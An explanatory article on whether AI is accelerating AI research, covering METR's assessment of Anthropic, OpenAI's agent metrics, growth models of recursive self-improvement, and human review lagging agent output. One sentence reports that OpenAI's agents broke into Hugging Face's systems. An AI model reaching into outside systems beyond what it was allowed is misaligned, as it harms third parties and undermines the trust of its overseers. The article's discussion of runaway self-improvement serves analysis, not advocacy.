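How much this advantage matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, agents without taste could still automate most of the work that advances the field. Anthropic also suggests that models may eventually acquire taste, as they eventually learned to explain why jokes are funny.

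Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and projects with Claude than the company can pursue. When there are many ideas and limited computing power, choosing among the ideas becomes more important, even if each one is small.

In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Measuring the amount of text may understate the agents' influence, because a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for one experiment takes thousands of lines. People made at least one large decision about priorities this year. Between January and September, the human work that OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77%, through hiring and researchers moving from other areas. The growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

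### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes or several hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that agents' real work inside AI companies shows they are far less capable than benchmarks suggest. On METR's benchmark, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. On real tasks, Naam puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

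To compare the same models on both scales, he converts their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into benchmark horizons, using the rule that the horizon doubles about every five points. The resulting horizon is roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and roughly six hours at Google, 41 times as long.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, but a specialist in the subject may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume such specialists, they would assign fewer hours to the same task. Naam accepts this point but replies that the gaps he reports are much larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten still leaves a factor of three or four.

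An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. Suppose a model has a benchmark horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%, but 15% of real requests are bound to fail because they are ambiguous or a tool is broken. To reach 80% overall, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others. On the curve METR uses, it does so only on tasks of up to an hour, so its 80% horizon falls from four hours to one. If 20% of requests were bound to fail, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for such cases, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

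The choice of 80% matters even more for the trend. Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon at this level grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. But one can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
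| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months on the benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents improved greatly on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Someone who checks every result and can tolerate a failed attempt would benefit from the improvement on long tasks, but someone who wants to leave agents unattended would mainly notice how little their dependability had improved.

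The calculation is rough because it draws each curve through only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the two groups. It also has every problem that OpenAI's success rates have, including changes in delegation. Even so, it suggests that Naam is right about reliability, and that his conclusion shouldn't be extended to everything agents do at these companies.

Naam also points out that Anthropic has released much less detail of this kind than OpenAI. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a comparable horizon for Claude at Anthropic, where the claims about automated research are among the strongest.

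## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the company figures described so far cover the work that goes into AI research, such as lines of code, experiments and completed tasks, which could all grow without better models arriving any sooner. METR therefore compared the models themselves, using a scale that covers both old and new ones.

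### One scale for several years of models

A single benchmark can't provide that scale. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out, because the best models come to answer nearly everything correctly. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index value to its expected score. The curve can be written as

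expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with C. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. GPT-5 mini, with an index value of about 142, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems in mathematics but 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, so FrontierMath has a higher D.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to a common scale. Suppose an old model scores 20% on an easy benchmark, a newer one scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and the newest scores 80% on the hard one. From each model to the next, the odds of a correct answer on the benchmark they share increase by a factor of 16. If a is 0.2 for both benchmarks, each step is ln(16)/0.2, or about 14 points. The oldest and newest models are then about 28 points apart, although they were never tested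 on the same benchmark.

The size of a point is arbitrary, because doubling every C and D and halving every a would leave all the expected scores unchanged. A model at 150 is not 25% better than one at 120. But the ratio of two growth rates on the same index does not depend on the size of a point, so METR can report that growth became 1.9 times as fast.

That ratio depends on getting the steepness of each curve right. If a is really 0.4 for the hard benchmark in the example, the second step is worth 7 points instead of 14. An analyst who used 0.2 would then see steady progress when progress had halved. Using 0.4 when the true value was 0.2 would make steady progress look as if it had halved. The risk is greatest for the newest benchmarks, which few models have taken, and it may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,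 a METR update on publicly available models, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

### What a faster rise means

METR's chart shows a recent rise of about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025. Naam used the rule that METR's time horizon doubles with about every five-point rise. By that rule, the horizon would have doubled every four months at the old rate and would double every two months at the new one.

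This does not mean that Claude became twice as useful in a year, or that Anthropic's researchers now work twice as fast. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers a program can check. A single index also averages different skills, so it can rise quickly when models improve greatly at mathematics and programming, even if their judgment about research hardly changes. For this reason, METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer ones.

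### Eleven weeks of access

METR carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements of training compute, records of improvements in training efficiency, staffing figures, spending on agents and the results of internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but not about particularly sensitive topics. The two Anthropic researchers who know most about measuring the acceleration met with METR frequently and did some of the data collection and analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

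The scores of unreleased models were especially valuable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of these models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer internal models rule this out.

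METR's researchers had not expected a large acceleration. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so a company has to keep adding people, computing power or other inputs just to maintain its pace. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreement remains within the team. The evidence is more convincing because it changed the minds of doubtful investigators, but outsiders can't see most of it.

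### Three ranges for one estimate

Accounts of the assessment quote different ranges for the speed-up because METR published several, and each describes a different kind of uncertainty.

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around the central estimate of 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The results of analysing the benchmarks in different ways |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values for the true acceleration that would not surprise METR |

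The confidence interval reflects how far the models' scores scatter around the fitted lines, but not the possibility that another method of analysis would be better. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a wider range that is more informative about that possibility, from hardly any change in Anthropic's pace to nearly a tripling. The range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's overall judgment, based partly on evidence other than benchmarks. Thezvi calls it a confidence interval, but METR does not attach a probability to it.

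The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. This could mean that other companies have accelerated less, or that Anthropic used to be unusually slow. Suppose the industry advanced by 15 points a year and then by 20, while one company went from 10 to 20. The company's pace doubled while the industry's rose by a third, so part of the company's acceleration came from reaching the industry's pace.

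METR acknowledges this problem. It says its estimate may be too high, partly because there are signs that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, was unusually low. If so, a ratio of 1.9 can be calculated correctly and still exaggerate how unusual the current pace is. METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

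### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

A single large improvement can look like faster growth for a while. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and halfway through one year it introduces a larger type of model that adds 10 points at once. Scores rise by 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, even though the rate before and after the jump is the same.

dprkay redrew METR's chart to see whether Mythos Preview could be such a jump. A jump alone does not fit the data, but a jump followed by a steeper slope fits quite well. The slope after it is then 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from an early version of the model. On this account, Anthropic's pace may be about double now but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

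Without the Mythos models, the smaller models that remain rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models do. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the Mythos models. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's output, in which case their recent growth would be a poor guide to the next few years.

With so few models, it is easy to find several lines that fit. dprkay also considers whether the whole bend is noise that happens to match what people expected. METR's confidence interval makes this unlikely under METR's method, but the interval would be too narrow if someone chose October 2025 as the turning point because the line appeared to bend there.

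### Why faster growth in training compute is an unlikely cause

Anthropic uses much more computing power to train its models than it did a year ago, but its rate of progress could still be the same. If each fourfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the index, and compute grew fourfold in 2025 and again in 2026, the scores would follow a straight line. Compute would have to grow faster than that to make the line steeper.

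METR had Anthropic's data on training compute, and one of its firmest conclusions is that faster growth in this compute did not cause the acceleration. Mythos Preview could still have been a one-off jump, however. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have received about as much compute as the long-term trend would predict, while the Claude Opus models released around the same time received less. If so, a change in how Anthropic divided its compute among models could affect individual scores even if total compute kept growing at the same rate.

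Other explanations are harder to exclude. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises METR's argument that hiring, new data or research breakthroughs may have started the acceleration but do not explain why it has lasted. That argument holds only if each effect wears off after a while. A company that keeps increasing its rate of hiring, or keeps making breakthroughs, could go on accelerating without much help from AI.

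### Where the figure of 80% comes from

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI added the other 0.8. AI's share was probably lower in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes played a large role. Models could do much less research work then, and their effects would have taken months to reach new models.

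Anthropic staff told METR that they benefited mainly from AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions were still less important. The Indian Express says people using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and METR considers them hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

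A twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with a doubling of the pace of progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes about 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process doubles in speed. But employees may have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or AI may have helped them produce more work of lower value. The survey answers make a large contribution from AI plausible, but they don't show that it is 80%.

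Anthropic's employees disagree about the cause. METR's public text quotes 11 researchers, and by dprkay's count two of them mentioned hiring. One ranked it first, and the other put it in the top two. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers cannot judge it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers another objection. The chips that run researchers' experiments are different from the compute that goes into training the final model, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the other. If AI lets researchers write experiments faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to run them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

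software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

Labour includes work by people and AI. If labour and the other input both double relative to their earlier trends, progress also doubles. The extra labour alone would have made progress only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so AI would account for 46% of the gain. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below 50%, and he argues that the result does not depend on this exact formula.

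But AI's share of the increase depends on the order of the calculation. If the extra compute is counted first, it raises progress to 2^0.45, or 1.37, times the old rate, and AI adds the remaining 0.63, giving it a share of 63% rather than 46%. One could credit AI with the whole doubling if Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them worth buying. These shares differ because they define AI's contribution differently, but how much Anthropic actually expanded its experiment compute is a factual question, and Tadepalli infers the answer from the company's incentives.

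### What Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify the conclusions that depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warns that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

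Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right choice, although it is still weighing the costs and benefits.

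This defence is reasonable for details of training methods that competitors could copy, but outsiders can't check whether it applies to every redaction without seeing the redacted text. Anthropic also has commercial interests in the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment, and faster progress might attract investors as well as alarm regulators. METR could compare Anthropic's claims with internal data, which reduces this problem, but a second group with the same access would reduce it further.

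Thezvi infers from METR's wording that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence, which may be true of the evidence for METR's main conclusion. But METR also says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it. So the redacted material may include reasons for doubt as well as confidence.

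### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had already reported an acceleration in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9. The three figures are compatible, since 1.5 was a lower bound and each later estimate could draw on newer models, but they are not independent because they rely heavily on the same company's data.

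McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a separate Anthropic analysis in the following weeks. Anthropic and METR still disagreed about whether the company's models had reached an internal threshold for research acceleration. Anthropic said in its August risk report that they had not yet done so, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

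### What OpenAI's numbers add

OpenAI has its own version of the index, on which leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The difference doesn't show that progress at OpenAI has accelerated by 17%, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods, so Epoch's average already includes any recent acceleration. A comparison like METR's would require OpenAI's own rate before August 2025. An earlier rate of 8 points a year would mean that OpenAI's pace has roughly doubled, while a rate of 16 would mean it has barely changed.

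Still, OpenAI's 16.4 is a reason to be cautious about applying METR's result to the whole industry. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, and if that reliably doubled the pace of progress, one might expect a larger gap between OpenAI and the long-term trend. Anthropic's earlier rate of about 15 points is close to Epoch's 14, which suggests that a point means roughly the same amount of progress on both indexes. If the same is true of OpenAI's points, Anthropic has recently been improving much faster than OpenAI. If not, some of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks.

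OpenAI has also published a measure that doesn't use benchmark questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text before post-training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI now expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's results on this measure began improving much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

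This measure also depends heavily on the period used for comparison. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which log-perplexity measured before post-training cannot detect. Almost any improvement after such a flat stretch would look like a dramatic acceleration. The scores can also change with how text is divided into tokens, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

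OpenAI's explanation of its own speed-up contrasts with METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. Both could be right, because the companies may differ and OpenAI was explaining only its gains in pretraining. If OpenAI and METR used the same measure and the same definition of AI's contribution and still reached different answers, they would be disagreeing about facts.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contrasts benchmark-based forecasts with how slowly OpenAI's agents have become more reliable at real work. This is a reason not to extend METR's finding about well-specified tasks to messier work, but it does not contradict that finding.

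Naam and METR differ on how benchmark progress relates to real work. He thinks the gap between benchmarks and practice is growing, while METR has seen evidence that Anthropic's index sometimes understates the growth in its models' real-world impact. Some of the difference may come from comparing reliability at one company with impact at another.

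## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but that pace could hold, slow or keep rising. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its software every 12 months, and a new coding agent cuts that to six. If the agent's help stays the same, the speed-up is a one-off, and later doublings will take six months each, or longer as the easy improvements run out. But if each doubling also makes the agent a better researcher, the next might take five months and the one after that four. The company would then keep accelerating without extra staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration.

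### A growth model with two exponents

Most work on this question uses a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) R^λ

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how little training compute a given ability requires. Doubling A halves that compute. R is the research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research input helps. It is 1 if doubling the input doubles progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

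Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = θ A^(−β) R^λ

If AI causes a one-time tenfold increase in R and λ is 0.5, A grows √10 (about 3.2) times as fast. Its growth then slows because A keeps rising while R stays at its new level.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R = kA for some constant k, and

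g = θ k^λ A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, even though AI does all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough for runaway growth, contrary to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good.

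Developers have to train and test each generation of AI before it can help build the next, so no real process can fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless this generation time rapidly approaches zero. But progress could still be extremely fast. If every generation takes three months and improves on the last by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, growth is faster than exponential but finite on any date.

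### Estimates of λ/β

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research input exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input.

Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling per year for both, which puts λ/β at the threshold of 1. Their software figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and they also list several other estimates. The last column below shows what each estimate would imply if research input triples every year.

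| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 study | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 study | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 study | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth in research input is uncertain too. If it only doubles each year, every ratio in the table is about 1.6 times higher.

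Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put λ/β above 1. Tadepalli reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). In his model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to take over new research tasks and to use less computing power on the tasks it already does. Both must happen fast enough, and faster progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. He estimates that the first is probably fast enough and that the second is right at the threshold.

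Tadepalli ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the runs. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other quantities together. The 49% doesn't account for the chance that the model itself is wrong.

### What happens when chips are scarce

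Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the R&D compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Adding more AI researchers is of limited use if they all have to wait for the same chips.

A simple formula shows how strict this limit can be. Let Y be research output, L research labour (by people and AI) and C computing power:

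Y = [0.5L^(−1) + 0.5C^(−1)]^(−1)

When L and C are both 1, Y is 1. If L rises to 10 and C stays at 1, Y is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As L grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so adding research labour alone can at most double output. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when only half of the work gets faster.

This version assumes that labour is a poor substitute for compute. The general version, known as a CES production function, is

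Y = [0.5L^ρ + 0.5C^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a higher ρ means easier substitution. When ρ is negative and C is 1, output can't exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). The table shows Y with compute fixed at 1.

| Research labour L | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

The ceiling of 32 also appears in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Researchers can substitute labour for compute by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models, or stopping hopeless runs early. The more experiments this replaces, the further extra labour can raise output on the same chips.

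Fixed compute also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because total research input no longer grows as fast as A. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill, gives annual growth rates of about 1.1 for software, 0.85 for labour and 1.3 for compute, on a logarithmic scale. If labour is the only research input, λ/β is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is above the threshold. If compute makes up two thirds of research input, combined input grows at about 1.15 and the ratio is a little below 1. If compute then stops growing, only the labour third of the input grows with the software, so the effective ratio falls to about 0.3. The same data can put the loop above or far below the threshold, depending on how compute is treated.

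### Evidence on substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour and compute replace each other from changes in their relative prices. A company that can easily substitute compute for labour will buy much more compute when chips get cheaper relative to salaries. In the CES formula, compute per researcher is proportional to the relative price of labour raised to the power σ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If the price of chips halves relative to salaries, compute per researcher rises fourfold with σ = 2 but only 1.4-fold with σ = 0.5.

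Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. Data quality is one concern. It is also unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models that companies release. If tests on small models are informative, a fixed set of chips can run many of them, and more efficient software lets the chips run even more. If only tests near full size are informative, the same chips can run fewer each year as the released models grow.

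It would also be hard to estimate ρ from small changes in staffing. Doubling labour in the formula raises output to 1.33 with ρ = −1, 1.40 with ρ = −0.2 and 1.41 with ρ close to 0. These results are nearly the same, even though output has a ceiling of 2 in the first case and none in the last. The forecasts depend on what happens after a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in labour, and no company has yet had such an increase while its compute stayed fixed.

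### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. They ask how much more research a company gets done for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

λ/β × u × 6.5 > 1,

where u is the proportional gain in research effort per index point. The 6.5 comes from past models, whose scores rose by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e, or 2.7. The researchers assume that more efficient software raises scores in the same way as more compute. With λ/β at 1, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Put differently, a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and those 4.5 points have to double research effort.

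To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start with February 2025, when Claude Code came out and studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time. In between, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The left side of the condition is then 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

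The estimate behind that conclusion could be too low or too high. Using the highest ratio in the table of estimates, 2.1, raises it to about 1.2, above the threshold. But staff probably overestimated their fourfold gain, and that gain applies only to their own work, which is just part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of that effort, the estimate drops to about 0.2.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points made staff only 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised the total to four times, the later points would be worth 14% each, just short of the threshold. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

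Even an acceleration that meets the condition may not last. AI may improve only some parts of the training process, and some of those have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at optimising AI software while its value in most other work rises slowly.

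### The case for a rapid acceleration

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) base their argument on the number of researchers. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, but full automation could add the equivalent of millions more because companies can copy AI systems. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

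Some researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress in months or less, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. The looser definition does not require λ/β to be above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates the initial jump in speed when research is automated from whether progress then speeds up or slows down. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about ten times as fast with ρ = −0.2. A year's worth of progress would then take about five weeks, at least until improvements became harder to find. With ρ = −1, research would only be twice as fast.

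The Forethought reports and the 22-author paper don't provide independent support for each other, because Eth and Davidson worked on both. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper's 22 authors accept that limited hardware, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They think the preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome these obstacles.

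Organising the work is a further obstacle. Epoch AI published an argument that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means to divide up, coordinate and combine their work. Coordination has usually kept pace with the number of researchers, but that number has never grown by millions in a short time. If coordination falls behind, λ is low and a thousandfold increase in labour has much less effect than the table suggests.

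*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, projected that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence in 2027. According to Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the project says that events are following the scenario more closely than even it expected. The scenario had AI completing 80% of 11-hour tasks by July 2026. Naam objects that the corresponding task length in OpenAI's own research was about 15 minutes, though this is weak evidence of how quickly the gap could close.

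### The case for slower or bounded progress

Naam estimates in his September article that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument that AI automates only short pieces of research and that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, so sustaining an acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet of faster progress, though METR's later findings at Anthropic have weakened that point. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

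The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas write that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive even as progress has sped up, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This suggests that β is above zero, as in other industries, but a loop can still accelerate if λ is larger than β.

METR has tested how soon AI runs out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones. METR looked for this pattern in the public NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human work, a very uncertain figure based partly on interviews with two contributors.

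Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then started from an already highly optimised version of the code. They found some improvements cheaply, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the models' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while further spending on people still produced improvements. This is good evidence that running the same agent for longer has steeply diminishing returns. But a self-sustaining acceleration depends on what the next, more capable agent can achieve, which a test with fixed models doesn't measure.

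The writer Dwarkesh Patel expects new models to go much further. AI recently went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and he thinks AI research resembles that kind of mathematics because both reward persistence and contain many overlooked improvements. Naam's account of where AI does best suggests that the comparison holds for only some AI research. In formal mathematics, a computer can check an answer almost perfectly without waiting for anything outside the software. Speeding up a kernel is similar, but testing a new architecture can mean training it at full size.

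Compute may also limit progress in a way that the CES formula leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, find that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, better algorithms stop helping until developers have more compute. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs, and that AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that suit small runs. Faster progress could also bring in revenue to pay for more chips, though building data centres takes much longer than copying software.

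### Measurements that would separate the views

Efficiency progress is the largest unknown in Tadepalli's model, and compute estimates for models trained since 2024 are poor. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish how much compute recent models used. Outsiders could then recalculate λ/β from those figures and the growth in research spending, adjusted for price changes. A self-sustaining loop becomes more likely if software gains keep speeding up while research staff and chips grow no faster than before. If the gains speed up only when companies buy more chips, compute is probably the limit.

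A company could measure u, the gain in research effort per index point, by randomly giving some teams a newer model and others an older one. If the two models were four points apart, u would be above the 15% threshold only if teams with the newer model got about 85% more research done. Cunningham and colleagues also derive u from spending, as γ times the share of the R&D budget that goes to running AI models. In older data, γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so even at the top of that range, companies would have to spend about half of their R&D budget on running AI models to reach the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Without the current figure, outsiders can't tell whether it is now 5% or 50%.

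To measure how easily labour and compute substitute for each other, companies could randomly vary how much of each teams receive. They could save money by using AI in place of the extra people. The differences between teams would have to be large, because the three versions of the formula predict almost identical outputs at twice the labour, but outputs of 1.8, 2.8 and 3.2 at ten times the labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both would be cheaper, but their answers would have the same weakness as developers' estimates of their own speed.

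## How people check and govern AI-built AI

At the peak of the Bun port, Claude agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, or 78,000 an hour. If a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour, it would take 260 to keep up. Bun is an extreme case, but the developer of tsc-rs also published a compiler without examining it line by line, and Anthropic reports that human review now slows the company's own work. People who build AI with AI therefore rely increasingly on automatic checks, and companies and lawmakers are arguing about what further checks are needed.

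### What an automated reviewer catches

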